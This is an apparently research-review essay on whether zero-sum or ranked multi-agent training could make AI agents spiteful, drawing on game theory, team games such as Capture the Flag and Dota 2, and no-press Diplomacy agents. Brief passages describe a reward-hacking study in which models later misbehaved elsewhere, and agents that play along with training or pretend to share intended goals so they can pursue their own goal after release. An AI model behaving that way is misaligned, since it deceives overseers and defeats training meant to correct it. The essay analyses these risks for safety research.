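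The wording of a prompt can change behaviour without any training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger language models cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma whose actions were labelled Cooperate and Defect. Changing the payoffs made no difference. When the experimenters renamed the actions Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture. Anyone who inferred λ from these choices would get different values for the same model depending on the labels.

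### Four ways that training might produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing the worst outcomes from AI, has made the most detailed case that training could make AI systems spiteful. Macé and colleagues, who wrote it, treat spite as a preference and not just a pattern of behaviour. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so they may outlast an agent's other habits. Spite also makes conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent gains more from winning and minds less when a fight destroys resources on both sides.

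Training could select for spite as a commitment device, as a proxy for reward, through imitation, or through a failure of generalization.

**Commitment.** Rivals may give way to an agent if they know it will give up some of its own payoff to hurt them. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, at no cost, and the price is 30 minus their total output. In the table, a spiteful firm has λ = −1/3.

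| Firms | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 |
| One spiteful, and its selfish rival knows | 12 and 9 | 108 and 81 |
| One spiteful, and its selfish rival doesn't know | 11.7 and 10 | 97.2 and 83.3 |
| Both spiteful, and both know | 11.25 and 11.25 | 84.4 and 84.4 |

The spiteful firm earns 108 because its rival cuts production in response. The firm still values harming its rival as an end in itself, but selection on profit keeps this preference because it leads the rival to produce less. If the rival did not respond this way, spite would reduce the firm's profit.

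*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, examines a model that includes this market as a case. If every agent plays the best reply given its own preferences, selection here settles at λ = −1/3. However, the paper shows that spite is no longer the only stable result once agents can commit to a fixed action and ignore their rivals' preferences. A small penalty for working out best replies is then enough for the ordinary selfish equilibrium action to win in any single game.

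Spite and altruism reappeared in the simulations of two games when learning a separate action for each game carried a large enough penalty. In one simulation, one game had strong harmful side effects and the other had weak beneficial ones. The population became spiteful even when it played the harmful game only about a tenth of the time.

None of this can happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player's best replies are the same for every λ below 1. Learning that an opponent is spiteful therefore gives a player no reason to give way. The commitment argument applies to general-sum games such as the market above or Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

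An agent that learns to value its opponent's losses as a proxy for reward will score well in a zero-sum game, but an agent that learns to value its own gains will score just as well. Zero-sum rewards remove the penalty for spite but give it no advantage, apart from the effects of effort and learning described above.

Some language models now go through a phase of competition between agents. One reader of the post had objected that they had not. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on zero-sum games to improve their reasoning. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a set-up for social language games in which the winner typically gets 1, the loser −1, and both players 0 for a draw.

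People sometimes retaliate when it does them no good, and an agent that copies them may learn to value retaliation. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's. A language model could pick up both habits from text without playing any games. Zero-sum training wouldn't correct either habit, and in a zero-sum game it is correct to assume that the two sides' interests conflict completely.

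A useful habit may generalize to situations where it does harm. Macé and colleagues give the example of two agents that cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If neither ever betrays the other, the punishment never happens during training, so training never corrects punishments that are far too harsh.

The evidence that bad behaviour can spread is better for cheating than for competition. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which language models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Winning a game within its rules is not cheating, so the analogy to zero-sum training is loose. The experiment shows that a narrow reward can have wide effects, but not that zero-sum rewards lead models to misbehave in other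 situations.

### Ranking agents by their scores

Macé and colleagues illustrate the proxy argument with agents selected for having the highest score in a group, which is different from giving agents zero-sum payoffs. Suppose an agent can choose between 5 points for each player, or 4 for itself and 0 for the other. If the trainers reward points, the agent should take the 5. If they reward only the higher scorer, it should take the 4, because 5 each is a tie. Ranking therefore favours an agent that will give up points to reduce its rival's, whereas a game with zero-sum points favours neither that agent nor a selfish one.

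The prize for ranking first is itself zero-sum, so an agent could learn to value the prize without caring about anyone's points. That agent would have no reason to harm others once the prize was gone. The danger is that an agent learns to value the gap in points instead.

Caspar Oesterheld, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, describes the same problem in tournaments between programs. Suppose a program occasionally gets a chance to lower its opponent's score by 100 points, undetected and without losing any points itself. It gains nothing from this if the organizers pay for points, but it may move up if they rank programs. Under ranking, it should even give up a few points to do it.

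The tournament is fully zero-sum when it has two entrants. More entrants usually weaken the incentive to harm an opponent, because a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. For example, an agent that maximizes its lead over the average of its rivals puts a weight of −1 on a single rival's score, but only −0.1 on each score if it has ten rivals. The incentive remains strong if only two entrants can realistically win and they can recognize each other.

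Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group, and the organizers rank it only within its own. Hurting an opponent then can't improve a program's rank. But each program plays about half as many opponents, which makes its score less reliable.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that competition might select for spite and other harmful dispositions when agents are scored relative to each other or have directly opposed goals. The largely unanswered questions it lists include whether relative scoring makes agents more prone to conflict and whether this effect survives further training.

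### Path-dependence

Training is path-dependent if the order of events affects which goal an agent ends up with. Macé and colleagues consider what preventing spite would require when path-dependence is high and when it is low. In both cases, they assume that developers have failed to give the agent the intended goals, because they think preventing spite would matter most then.

If path-dependence is high, an agent first picks up rough motives that help it earn reward, and some of these later become a stable goal. By then the agent understands how its training works, and it earns high reward mainly so that it can pursue that goal after release. To prevent spite, developers would need to predict which early motives a training method produces and which goal those motives become. Macé and colleagues are unsure that either prediction is possible.

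A game in which harming the other player lowers the agent's own payoff could correct a spiteful agent if it is introduced early in training. Later, the agent could choose the harmless option just to get through training, leaving its λ unchanged. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* separately recommends ordering training environments so that agents learn simple kinds of cooperation before harder ones. The maze experiments suggest that early goals can persist, but order had a small effect overall, which is a reason not to rely on timing alone.

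If path-dependence is low, the final goal depends only on which policies score best and which of those the network learns most easily. Macé and colleagues suggest that less adversarial training might then mean less spite. But in a purely zero-sum game every λ below 1 scores equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its biases. Halving the number of such games would not change that unless the remaining training included games where different values of λ lead to different play. Reducing adversarial training also fails if the network's biases favour agents that only pretend to share the goals of their training.

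### Proposed remedies

Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on absolute scores instead of relative ones, and rewarding them partly for benefiting others. Both changes can only make a difference in games whose total payoff can vary. In a two-player zero-sum game, if one player's payoff is X, the other's payoff Y is −X. The lead X − Y is then 2X, so relative and absolute scoring favour the same policies. Adding a reward of μ times Y gives (1 − μ)X, which still favours the same policies as long as μ is below 1.

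They also propose replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities without selecting for spite. They make an exception where this would interfere with safety methods such as debate, but they don't argue that debate is less likely to cause spite. Developers would need evidence that the replacement tasks don't make their systems much less capable.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train one language model to attack and another to defend in a game that is not zero-sum. However, as in the market example, a general-sum game can favour spite where a zero-sum game would be neutral. Macé and colleagues therefore recommend removing games like Chicken, in which one side's aggression makes aggression less worthwhile for the other.

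Removing spite does not produce kindness either. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning on general-sum games made initially cooperative language models opportunistic. We should expect this, because rewarding X alone favours λ near 0 over positive weights. Directly rewarding good behaviour may work better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, and the models also improved in areas outside the training (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026).

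The other proposals are to filter spiteful examples out of the data, to instruct the people who provide demonstrations, and to search for situations that provoke spite and penalize it there. The last proposal requires a way to tell spite from justified punishment, which Macé and colleagues say is still missing.

Macé and colleagues also consider how preventing spite could backfire. If an AI system that shares human values seems less willing to fight, its rivals may offer it worse deals. In the market example, a firm that gives up its spite while facing a selfish rival sees its profit fall from 108 to 100. They expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the system is or may already have committed to a course of action. If the system doesn't share human values, making it easier to exploit is less of a worry. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more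 likely to help than to harm, but they are not confident it can be done in a misaligned system.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since started to test the argument. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its researchers investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games generalizes to spitefulness, but had not yet published the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) gave the centre £74,344 for a project on whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal.

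## Agents trained to beat other teams, playing with human teammates

In a zero-sum contest between teams, an agent practises helping its teammates as well as beating its opponents. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI let people replace some of the teammates their agents had trained with, and the agents were still useful partners.

Teamwork of this kind doesn't show that an agent cares about its teammate. Suppose two pairs play, and both members of one pair receive R while both opponents receive −R. An agent that puts a weight λ_T on its teammate's payoff and λ_O on each opponent's maximizes

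R + λ_T·R − 2λ_O·R = (1 + λ_T − 2λ_O)R.

All agents for which the bracket is positive prefer the same policies, so an agent with λ_T = 0 will still defend its teammate whenever that helps the team win. Team games can test the narrower question of whether an agent still plays well with a teammate it did not train with.

### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) describes DeepMind agents trained on the capture-the-flag mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

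DeepMind trained 30 agents at once. For each game, the system picked one agent, added three others of similar skill, and split the four at random into two teams. An agent's teammate in one game could be its opponent in the next, so each agent had to cope with partners whose habits differed from its own.

Wins and losses alone gave the agents too little to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward that weighted 13 events, such as picking up a flag. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, with small random changes to these weights. Late in training, the weight on tagging an opponent had doubled. Selection for winning thus produced a direct reward for setting an opponent back, much like the proxy Macé and colleagues worry about. But a tag also clears the way to the flag, and agents do not necessarily come to value what their training rewards.

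Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in tournaments of eight. Each played seven games on randomly mixed teams of people and agents. The organizers did not tell players which others were agents, and players could not communicate.

Pairs of agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then only about 5 per cent of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met, but the evidence is weak because the agents were also better players. They landed 80 per cent of their attempted tags, against 48 per cent for people, so an agent could have won some of those games while largely ignoring its partner. Games in which the agent's partner stood still would have been a useful comparison.

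Participants in a survey rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to *Capture the Flag* (2019), a post on DeepMind's website by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues. The post does not include the scores or the survey questions. A teammate who captures many flags may seem collaborative simply because the team keeps winning.

Another test, "fetch", removed the opponents, which made it a common-payoff game. Two copies of an agent collected flags on an unfamiliar map.

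| Agents | Trained on | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | No training | 14 |
| Simple agent, self-play | Capture the Flag | 9 |
| Simple agent, population | Capture the Flag | 14 |
| Full agent, population | Capture the Flag | 37 |
| Full agent, population | Fetch | 44 |

The full agents trained on Capture the Flag scored 84 per cent as much as those trained on fetch itself, so most of what they had learned still worked without a rival. The seven-flag difference might reflect defensive habits, such as guarding a base that nobody attacks, but less practice at fetch would explain it equally well. The simple agents did better after training in a population than after self-play. This doesn't show that population training helps agents play with unfamiliar teammates, because each agent's partner in fetch was a copy of itself, and the population method also tuned the learning settings.

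### OpenAI Five and team spirit

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, attack each other's bases. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing it, controlled each hero with a copy of the same neural network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system trained by self-play. The latest version played against itself in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest. Its teammates in training were always copies of itself.

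Heroes earned rewards for winning and for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold. Both teams can collect gold at the same time, so these rewards were not zero-sum to begin with. OpenAI made them zero-sum by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's. It also shared rewards within a team, using a number τ that it called team spirit:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ_i is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and r_i is the hero's reward after sharing. Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2.

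After sharing and subtraction, a hero's reward weights its own earnings by 1 − 0.8τ, each teammate's by 0.2τ, and each enemy's by −0.2. Dividing the teammate and enemy weights by the hero's own weight gives λ for each.

| Team spirit τ | λ for each teammate | λ for each enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the main training run. By the end, a hero gained as much when an enemy lost a point of reward as when the hero itself earned one. The reward formula was therefore spiteful towards enemies and fully prosocial towards teammates. Finding out whether the network learned corresponding dispositions would require tests outside Dota 2.

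Team spirit (τ) started low to make learning easier. When teammates share all their rewards, a hero is rewarded for things it had no part in, so it is harder to learn which of its own actions worked. In small-scale tests, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, and τ = 0.5 did best once the agents had reached medium skill. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later on. However, a second full-scale run, in which τ had only reached 0.8, won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so complete sharing was not necessary for very strong play.

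OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019. At the same event, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with agents filling the other places on both teams. *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* (WIN.gg) reports that each team had three agents. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it was surprised how well this worked. The company had considered a cooperative match the year before but assumed that the agents would need special training. *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (World Economic Forum, 2018) had already reported that the agents kept cooperating when a person replaced one of them.

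Most of the evidence from the event is impressions. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported by the agents and enjoyed playing with them. Sheever described an agent that sacrificed its hero to save hers, and said that "he believed in me". The reward is enough to explain the sacrifice without any such belief. At τ = 1 all five teammates share the penalty for a hero's death equally, so agents are rewarded for any sacrifice that helps the team enough. The result of the match doesn't measure cooperation either, because both sides had agents.

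OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. WIN.gg reported that 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode and 15,019 tried the competitive one. Neither the win rate nor the number of players measures how well the agents played alongside people. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to compare mixed teams with all-human and all-agent teams against the same opponents.

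### Unfamiliar teammates in a 2026 experiment

In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an unfamiliar member joins a trained team. In their game, two teams of five fight, and each player has a class with its own abilities. The Priest, for example, can heal teammates but cannot attack. The basic reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with small extra rewards during training for actions such as kills and useful healing. They trained agents using six learning methods, and each agent's teammates during training were always copies of itself.

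They then took the five-player team from the method that had won their tournament and replaced one player with a player of the same class from another method. Of the 25 resulting teams, 24 did worse than the original by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, in games normally won by the first team to reach 20 points. Four of the 25 lost more often than they won.

Some of this loss may have come from replacing a strong player with a weaker one, but the players' positions suggest that coordination also failed. Healing and protective effects reach only nearby teammates, and the farther a newcomer stood from the others, the more points the team lost. The other four agents stood almost exactly where they always did. Relative to the damage each player took, their Priest healed 19 of the 20 newcomers it played with less than it had healed the agents they replaced. Every player had trained to win the same game,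 so private conventions explain the failure better than hostility does. Agents trained on purely common-payoff games, such as Overcooked and Hanabi, have the same problem.

The game's lead developer, an expert player, also found the agents to be poor teammates. The developer first controlled a whole team and beat the tournament winner in all three games. The developer then played the Mage alongside four of the winner's agents, against a team trained by another method, and won two of three games by margins within the range that the agents achieved without a human. But the developer rated the partnership 1 out of 7 for fluency, trust and predictability, and reported adapting to the agents while they did not adapt in return. The developer's workload score was 57.5 out of 100 when playing with the agents and 22.5 when playing against them.

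This evidence comes from three cooperative games played by one person, who had designed the game and knew which teammates were agents. It still shows that a team can score normally while cooperating poorly. DeepMind's agents may have made better partners because they had trained with a changing set of teammates. But OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, and its testers were happy with it. The three projects measured cooperation too differently for a direct comparison.

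### Skills that carried over from hide-and-seek

Competitive training can also help with tasks that involve no opponent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. Each hider received 1 when no hider was visible and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents were not directly rewarded for using the movable boxes and ramps in the playing area, but the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away.

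Baker and colleagues next gave these agents five new tasks and compared their performance with that of agents that started from scratch and agents that had first learned to explore through rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both comparisons |
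| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Remember how many boxes went to each side of a wall | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The shelter result is surprising, since the hiders had built shelters for most of their training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse their way of perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too entangled to separate and apply elsewhere. All the differences were small, and most comparisons used only three training runs.

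None of the tasks required the agent to deal with another player, so the results measure only skill. An agent that had learned to obstruct others might have had no occasion to do so. Before each test, the experimenters reset the network's final layer, and in four of the five tasks they then trained the agent further, so it could also have lost the habit.

### Players on neither side

In the human trials, too, every player was either a teammate or an opponent. *MARL-BattleGrounds* gives its agents a label marking each player as an ally or an enemy. OpenAI Five had a third label for neutral units, but these included creatures such as Roshan, which players try to kill. None of these categories fits a stranger with its own goals. Competitive training doesn't necessarily harm cooperation with an assigned teammate, but an agent that protects its teammates could still ignore, help or attack a stranger.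 Diplomacy lets players choose their allies, but they all still compete for territory.

An experimenter could add a bystander to Capture the Flag that collects something other than flags and doesn't affect either team's score. If the agents went out of their way to tag the bystander, even though this lost their own team time, that might be a sign of spite. The bystander would have to look different from the players on both teams, or the agents might mistake it for an opponent.

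A market would be a more natural setting. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which agents produce, trade and eat fruit, each for its own reward, with no assigned sides. The agents learned to trade from scratch, so the study does not test transfer. To test it, researchers could place agents first trained in team contests in the same market as untrained ones. If the team-trained agents were only slower to trade, a lack of relevant skill could explain it, but blocking other traders even when this reduced their own reward would suggest spite.

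## Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a constant-sum game in which players have to help their rivals. Researchers have used it to test how agents cooperate when they are rewarded only for their own score. In the no-press version, players can't send messages and can communicate only through their moves. (Cicero, a later agent, played the version with negotiation.)

### The rules

Seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) each start with three or four armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A power captures a centre by occupying it, and can keep more units as it gains centres. A power that controls 18 centres wins outright.

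Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province, so an attack needs more supporting units than the defence has.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example in which France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, Germany orders its army in Munich there too, and neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseilles, which cancels the support.

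A unit can also support another power's unit, which is the main way to cooperate without messages. The support order has no effect unless it matches the other unit's actual order. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that players also use support orders to propose alliances, and that some even submit impossible orders as signals. For example, Russia might "support" an English army's move from Paris to London to suggest that France should attack England.

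If nobody reaches 18 centres, the remaining players can agree to a draw. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe two common ways to score one. Draw-size scoring gives every survivor an equal share. Sum-of-squares scoring gives player i

C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²),

where C_i is the number of centres that player i controls. The scores add up to 1 under either system, so seven equally good players would average about 14.3 per cent each.

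### When helping a rival pays

Suppose three powers are left, and A can help B take a centre from C. With sum-of-squares scoring, the scores if the game ended in a draw would be:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres before | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Score before | 14.7% | 18.7% | 66.6% |
| Centres after | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Score after | 15.2% | 23.8% | 61.0% |

A gains no centre, but its score rises because the sum of the squares falls. Helping B also makes it harder for C to reach 18 centres, at which point A would score zero.

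A selfish agent should therefore help B, and so should one that dislikes both rivals equally, because equal social weights on all rivals cancel out when the total is fixed. Helping B is therefore not evidence of goodwill, though refusing would suggest a mistake or a particular dislike of B. In this example, an agent indifferent to C would refuse if its weight on B were below about −0.1.

### How DipNet's support changed with self-play

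Paquette and colleagues collected more than 150,000 human games and trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the players' orders. They then trained a copy of this network further by self-play. Its reward was the average of two scores. The first added a point for each centre gained and subtracted one for each centre lost. The second gave 34 points to an outright winner or, in a draw, divided them in proportion to the players' centres. The reward was only approximately constant-sum, because some centres start unowned and a player can gain one without another player losing it.

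Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games among the agents to see how they cooperated, and counted support orders for other powers' units. They called such an order effective if the supported attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column of the table is the product of the two percentages.

| Players | Support orders that were for another power | Share of these that were effective | Effective support for others, per 10,000 support orders |
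|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 113 |
| Imitation agent | 7.4% | 10.2% | 75 |
| Self-play agent | 9.1% | 5.3% | 48 |
| Imitation agent that could not see the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 8 |

After self-play, the agent supported others more often but less effectively, so its effective support fell by about a third. The agent that could not see the board supported others more often than either main agent, even though it could not tell which orders would help, so frequent support needn't mean good cooperation.

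The effectiveness figures also have a limitation, because support that turns out to be unnecessary counts as ineffective even if it worked as a signal or discouraged an attack. People supported other powers about as often with messages as without them, but 23.6 per cent of their support was effective with messages, compared with 7.7 per cent without. Knowing what the other player intends seems to matter a great deal, even when players are similarly willing to help.

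Despite the decline, the self-play agent's overall skill rating was about the same as the imitation agent's. A single self-play agent won 14.0 per cent of its games against six imitation agents, while a single imitation agent won 6.2 per cent against six self-play agents. Training on its own score may have taught the self-play agent to win in ways that relied less on coordinating with others, but the agent still offered support.

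### SearchBot's attacks on potential allies

Gray and colleagues built SearchBot by adding a search procedure to a network that imitates people. On each turn, SearchBot considers a limited set of likely actions for each of the seven players. It repeatedly simulates their choices, shifting each player towards the actions that would have scored higher for that player. It estimates the score from a combination of actions by simulating a few more turns in which everyone plays as the imitation network predicts.

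SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6 per cent in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, where it ranked 17th of 901 players. But near the end of games, when one power was about to win unless the others worked together, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed a game in which SearchBot played France. SearchBot needed to stop attacking Germany and help Italy, but it never did, and another player won. Goff blamed "AI greed". SearchBot's search ranks actions by its own expected score and gives no value to a rival's loss, although its moves could look spiteful because they harmed other players and badly hurt its own position.

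Gray and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations. They confirmed that in some positions, none of the actions SearchBot considered could have prevented the loss. Players have more units late in the game, so a small sample covers less of their possible actions. The network also had relatively little data on late positions, and its input included only the current board and the latest orders, which may have made it bad at predicting how others would respond to an attack.

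### DORA with unfamiliar players

SearchBot's knowledge of the game came from people. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. DORA started with random networks and learned by self-play. Like SearchBot, it searched one turn ahead, but it estimated scores from its own games. It also tried small changes to promising actions to find ones that its network would not have proposed.

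DORA was first trained on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is strictly zero-sum. Five strong human players, including the top-ranked player on the website, played a total of 26 games against it. Its average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 of its games as Austria.

A separate DORA agent, trained on the seven-player game, had much more trouble with unfamiliar players. In each test, one agent played with six copies of another.

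| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A single SearchBot scored far less than 14.3 per cent against six DORAs, when it should have scored more than that if DORA were simply the weaker agent. Each agent did badly when outnumbered by the other, which suggests that how well an agent plays depends on whether the others play the same way.

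The comparison between two DORA runs is even stronger evidence. Both used the same training method and reward, and differed only in their random starting point. Yet each scored well below an equal share when it played among copies of the other. Even if one run was somewhat stronger, that cannot explain why both did badly.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by supposing that the game has several incompatible equilibria. For example, two allies may want to take a province from a third player. One has to attack while the other supports, and it doesn't matter which ally does which. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nobody attacks. A group that always uses one arrangement can do well with it, but a newcomer used to the other will keep submitting orders that don't match. Equilibria are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, so this problem does not arise in France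 against Austria.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used self-play to further train an agent that began with human play, but kept using the human-trained network to propose actions during training. Against six SearchBots, the agent averaged 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. The extra self-play seems to have moved it away from what worked with human-like players. Against six DORAs, it scored only 3.2 per cent.

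The low scores do not prove that each DORA had reached an exact equilibrium, because its networks may also have misjudged positions that never came up in games among copies of itself. Mismatched conventions would produce such positions, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In both cases, the agent would be harming its own results by misjudging what would happen.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

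One remedy is to penalize an agent for departing from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version of this piKL. They first train a network to imitate people. For each position, this gives an anchor policy τ, where τ(a) is the predicted probability that a person would choose action a. The search then looks for a policy π that maximizes

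u(π) − w·D(π‖τ).

The term u(π) is the player's expected score, given what the others do. The term D(π‖τ), called the KL divergence, measures how far π departs from human play:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows when π often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The number w sets the size of the penalty. (Jacob and colleagues write it as λ, but it has nothing to do with the social weight.)

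If the others' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(u(a)/w). Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. With w = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15 per cent of the time. With w = 0.01, the penalty matters less, and it chooses B about 94 per cent of the time. If the two actions had equal expected scores, it would copy the human proportions.

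The search uses the same formula for the other players, so it predicts that they will also behave partly like people. This helps the agent follow conventions. Two ways of arranging an attack might be equally good if everyone agreed on one, but if people usually use the first, an agent that predicts this will do better by using it too.

Jacob and colleagues found that with w = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With w = 0.001, piKL scored higher and predicted human orders better than search with no penalty. DORA's most likely order matched the human player's only 29.1 per cent of the time.

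### Diplodocus against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) combined this penalty with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. During its search, Diplodocus draws a value of w for each player at random, since some people play more predictably than others. When it chooses its own orders, it uses a small fixed value, 0.0001 after the first turn. It therefore predicts human-like play from others but chooses its own orders mostly to maximize its score.

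Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament with 62 people. Diplodocus-High had trained with larger penalties than Diplodocus-Low. The other two agents were DORA and BRBot, which had trained to maximize its score against six imitations of people. Each agent played 50 games, always with six people. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one. The organizers paid the people by the hour to discourage collusion.

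| Agent | Other players in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies kept close to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies kept close to human play, some only loosely | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies, with no human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants (people and agents) who played at least five games, and come from a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. The margins are one standard error, so the results do not show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. The gap between DORA and the three agents that had learned from human games is large. A contractor ended some of the first 80 or so games too early, which may have affected the scores slightly.

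Three experts then reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with. Two thought that Diplodocus-Low cooperated fairly well, but the third rated it poor. Two experts preferred Diplodocus-Low, and one of them wanted least to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself".

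The experts complained that DORA started too many fights, missed chances to support potential allies, and in one game attacked its only ally. One expert thought it did try to cooperate but tended to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". In particular, DORA did not seem to allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly appeared to play as if Russia would not attack. If that reading is right, some of the spite in these games came from people, and DORA failed to anticipate it.

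### Conventions, weak support or hostility

DORA's results are more consistent with mismatched conventions than with hostility. All four agents in the tournament pursued only their own share of a fixed total, so this goal alone cannot explain why DORA did so much worse. Bakhtin and colleagues got better results by adding human data and human-like training partners, without rewarding the agent for other players' scores.

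However, human data could have changed more than conventions. People who play Diplomacy sometimes repay favours or hold grudges, and an agent trained to imitate them may do the same. It would be useful to compare an agent trained with human-like partners but no penalty on its own play with one trained with the penalty but only self-play partners, starting both from random networks. BRBot resembles the first agent, but it started from a network trained to imitate people.

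DipNet's self-play agent provides the clearest evidence that effective support declined. To find out why, researchers could identify every position in which supporting another power would have raised the agent's expected score, and record what the agent did. If it offered no support, it may have missed the opportunity, whereas if it supported the wrong move, the problem was coordination. Researchers could then let the agent learn from many games with the same partners to see whether the mismatch can be corrected.

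For agents that search, researchers can also look at the estimates behind an attack. If DORA attacks an ally because it predicts a gain of 3 percentage points, and then loses 5, it made a bad prediction. If it attacks even though its own estimates are consistently higher for keeping the peace, a grudge against that player is more plausible. Researchers would need to repeat the position many times, because these agents choose partly at random.

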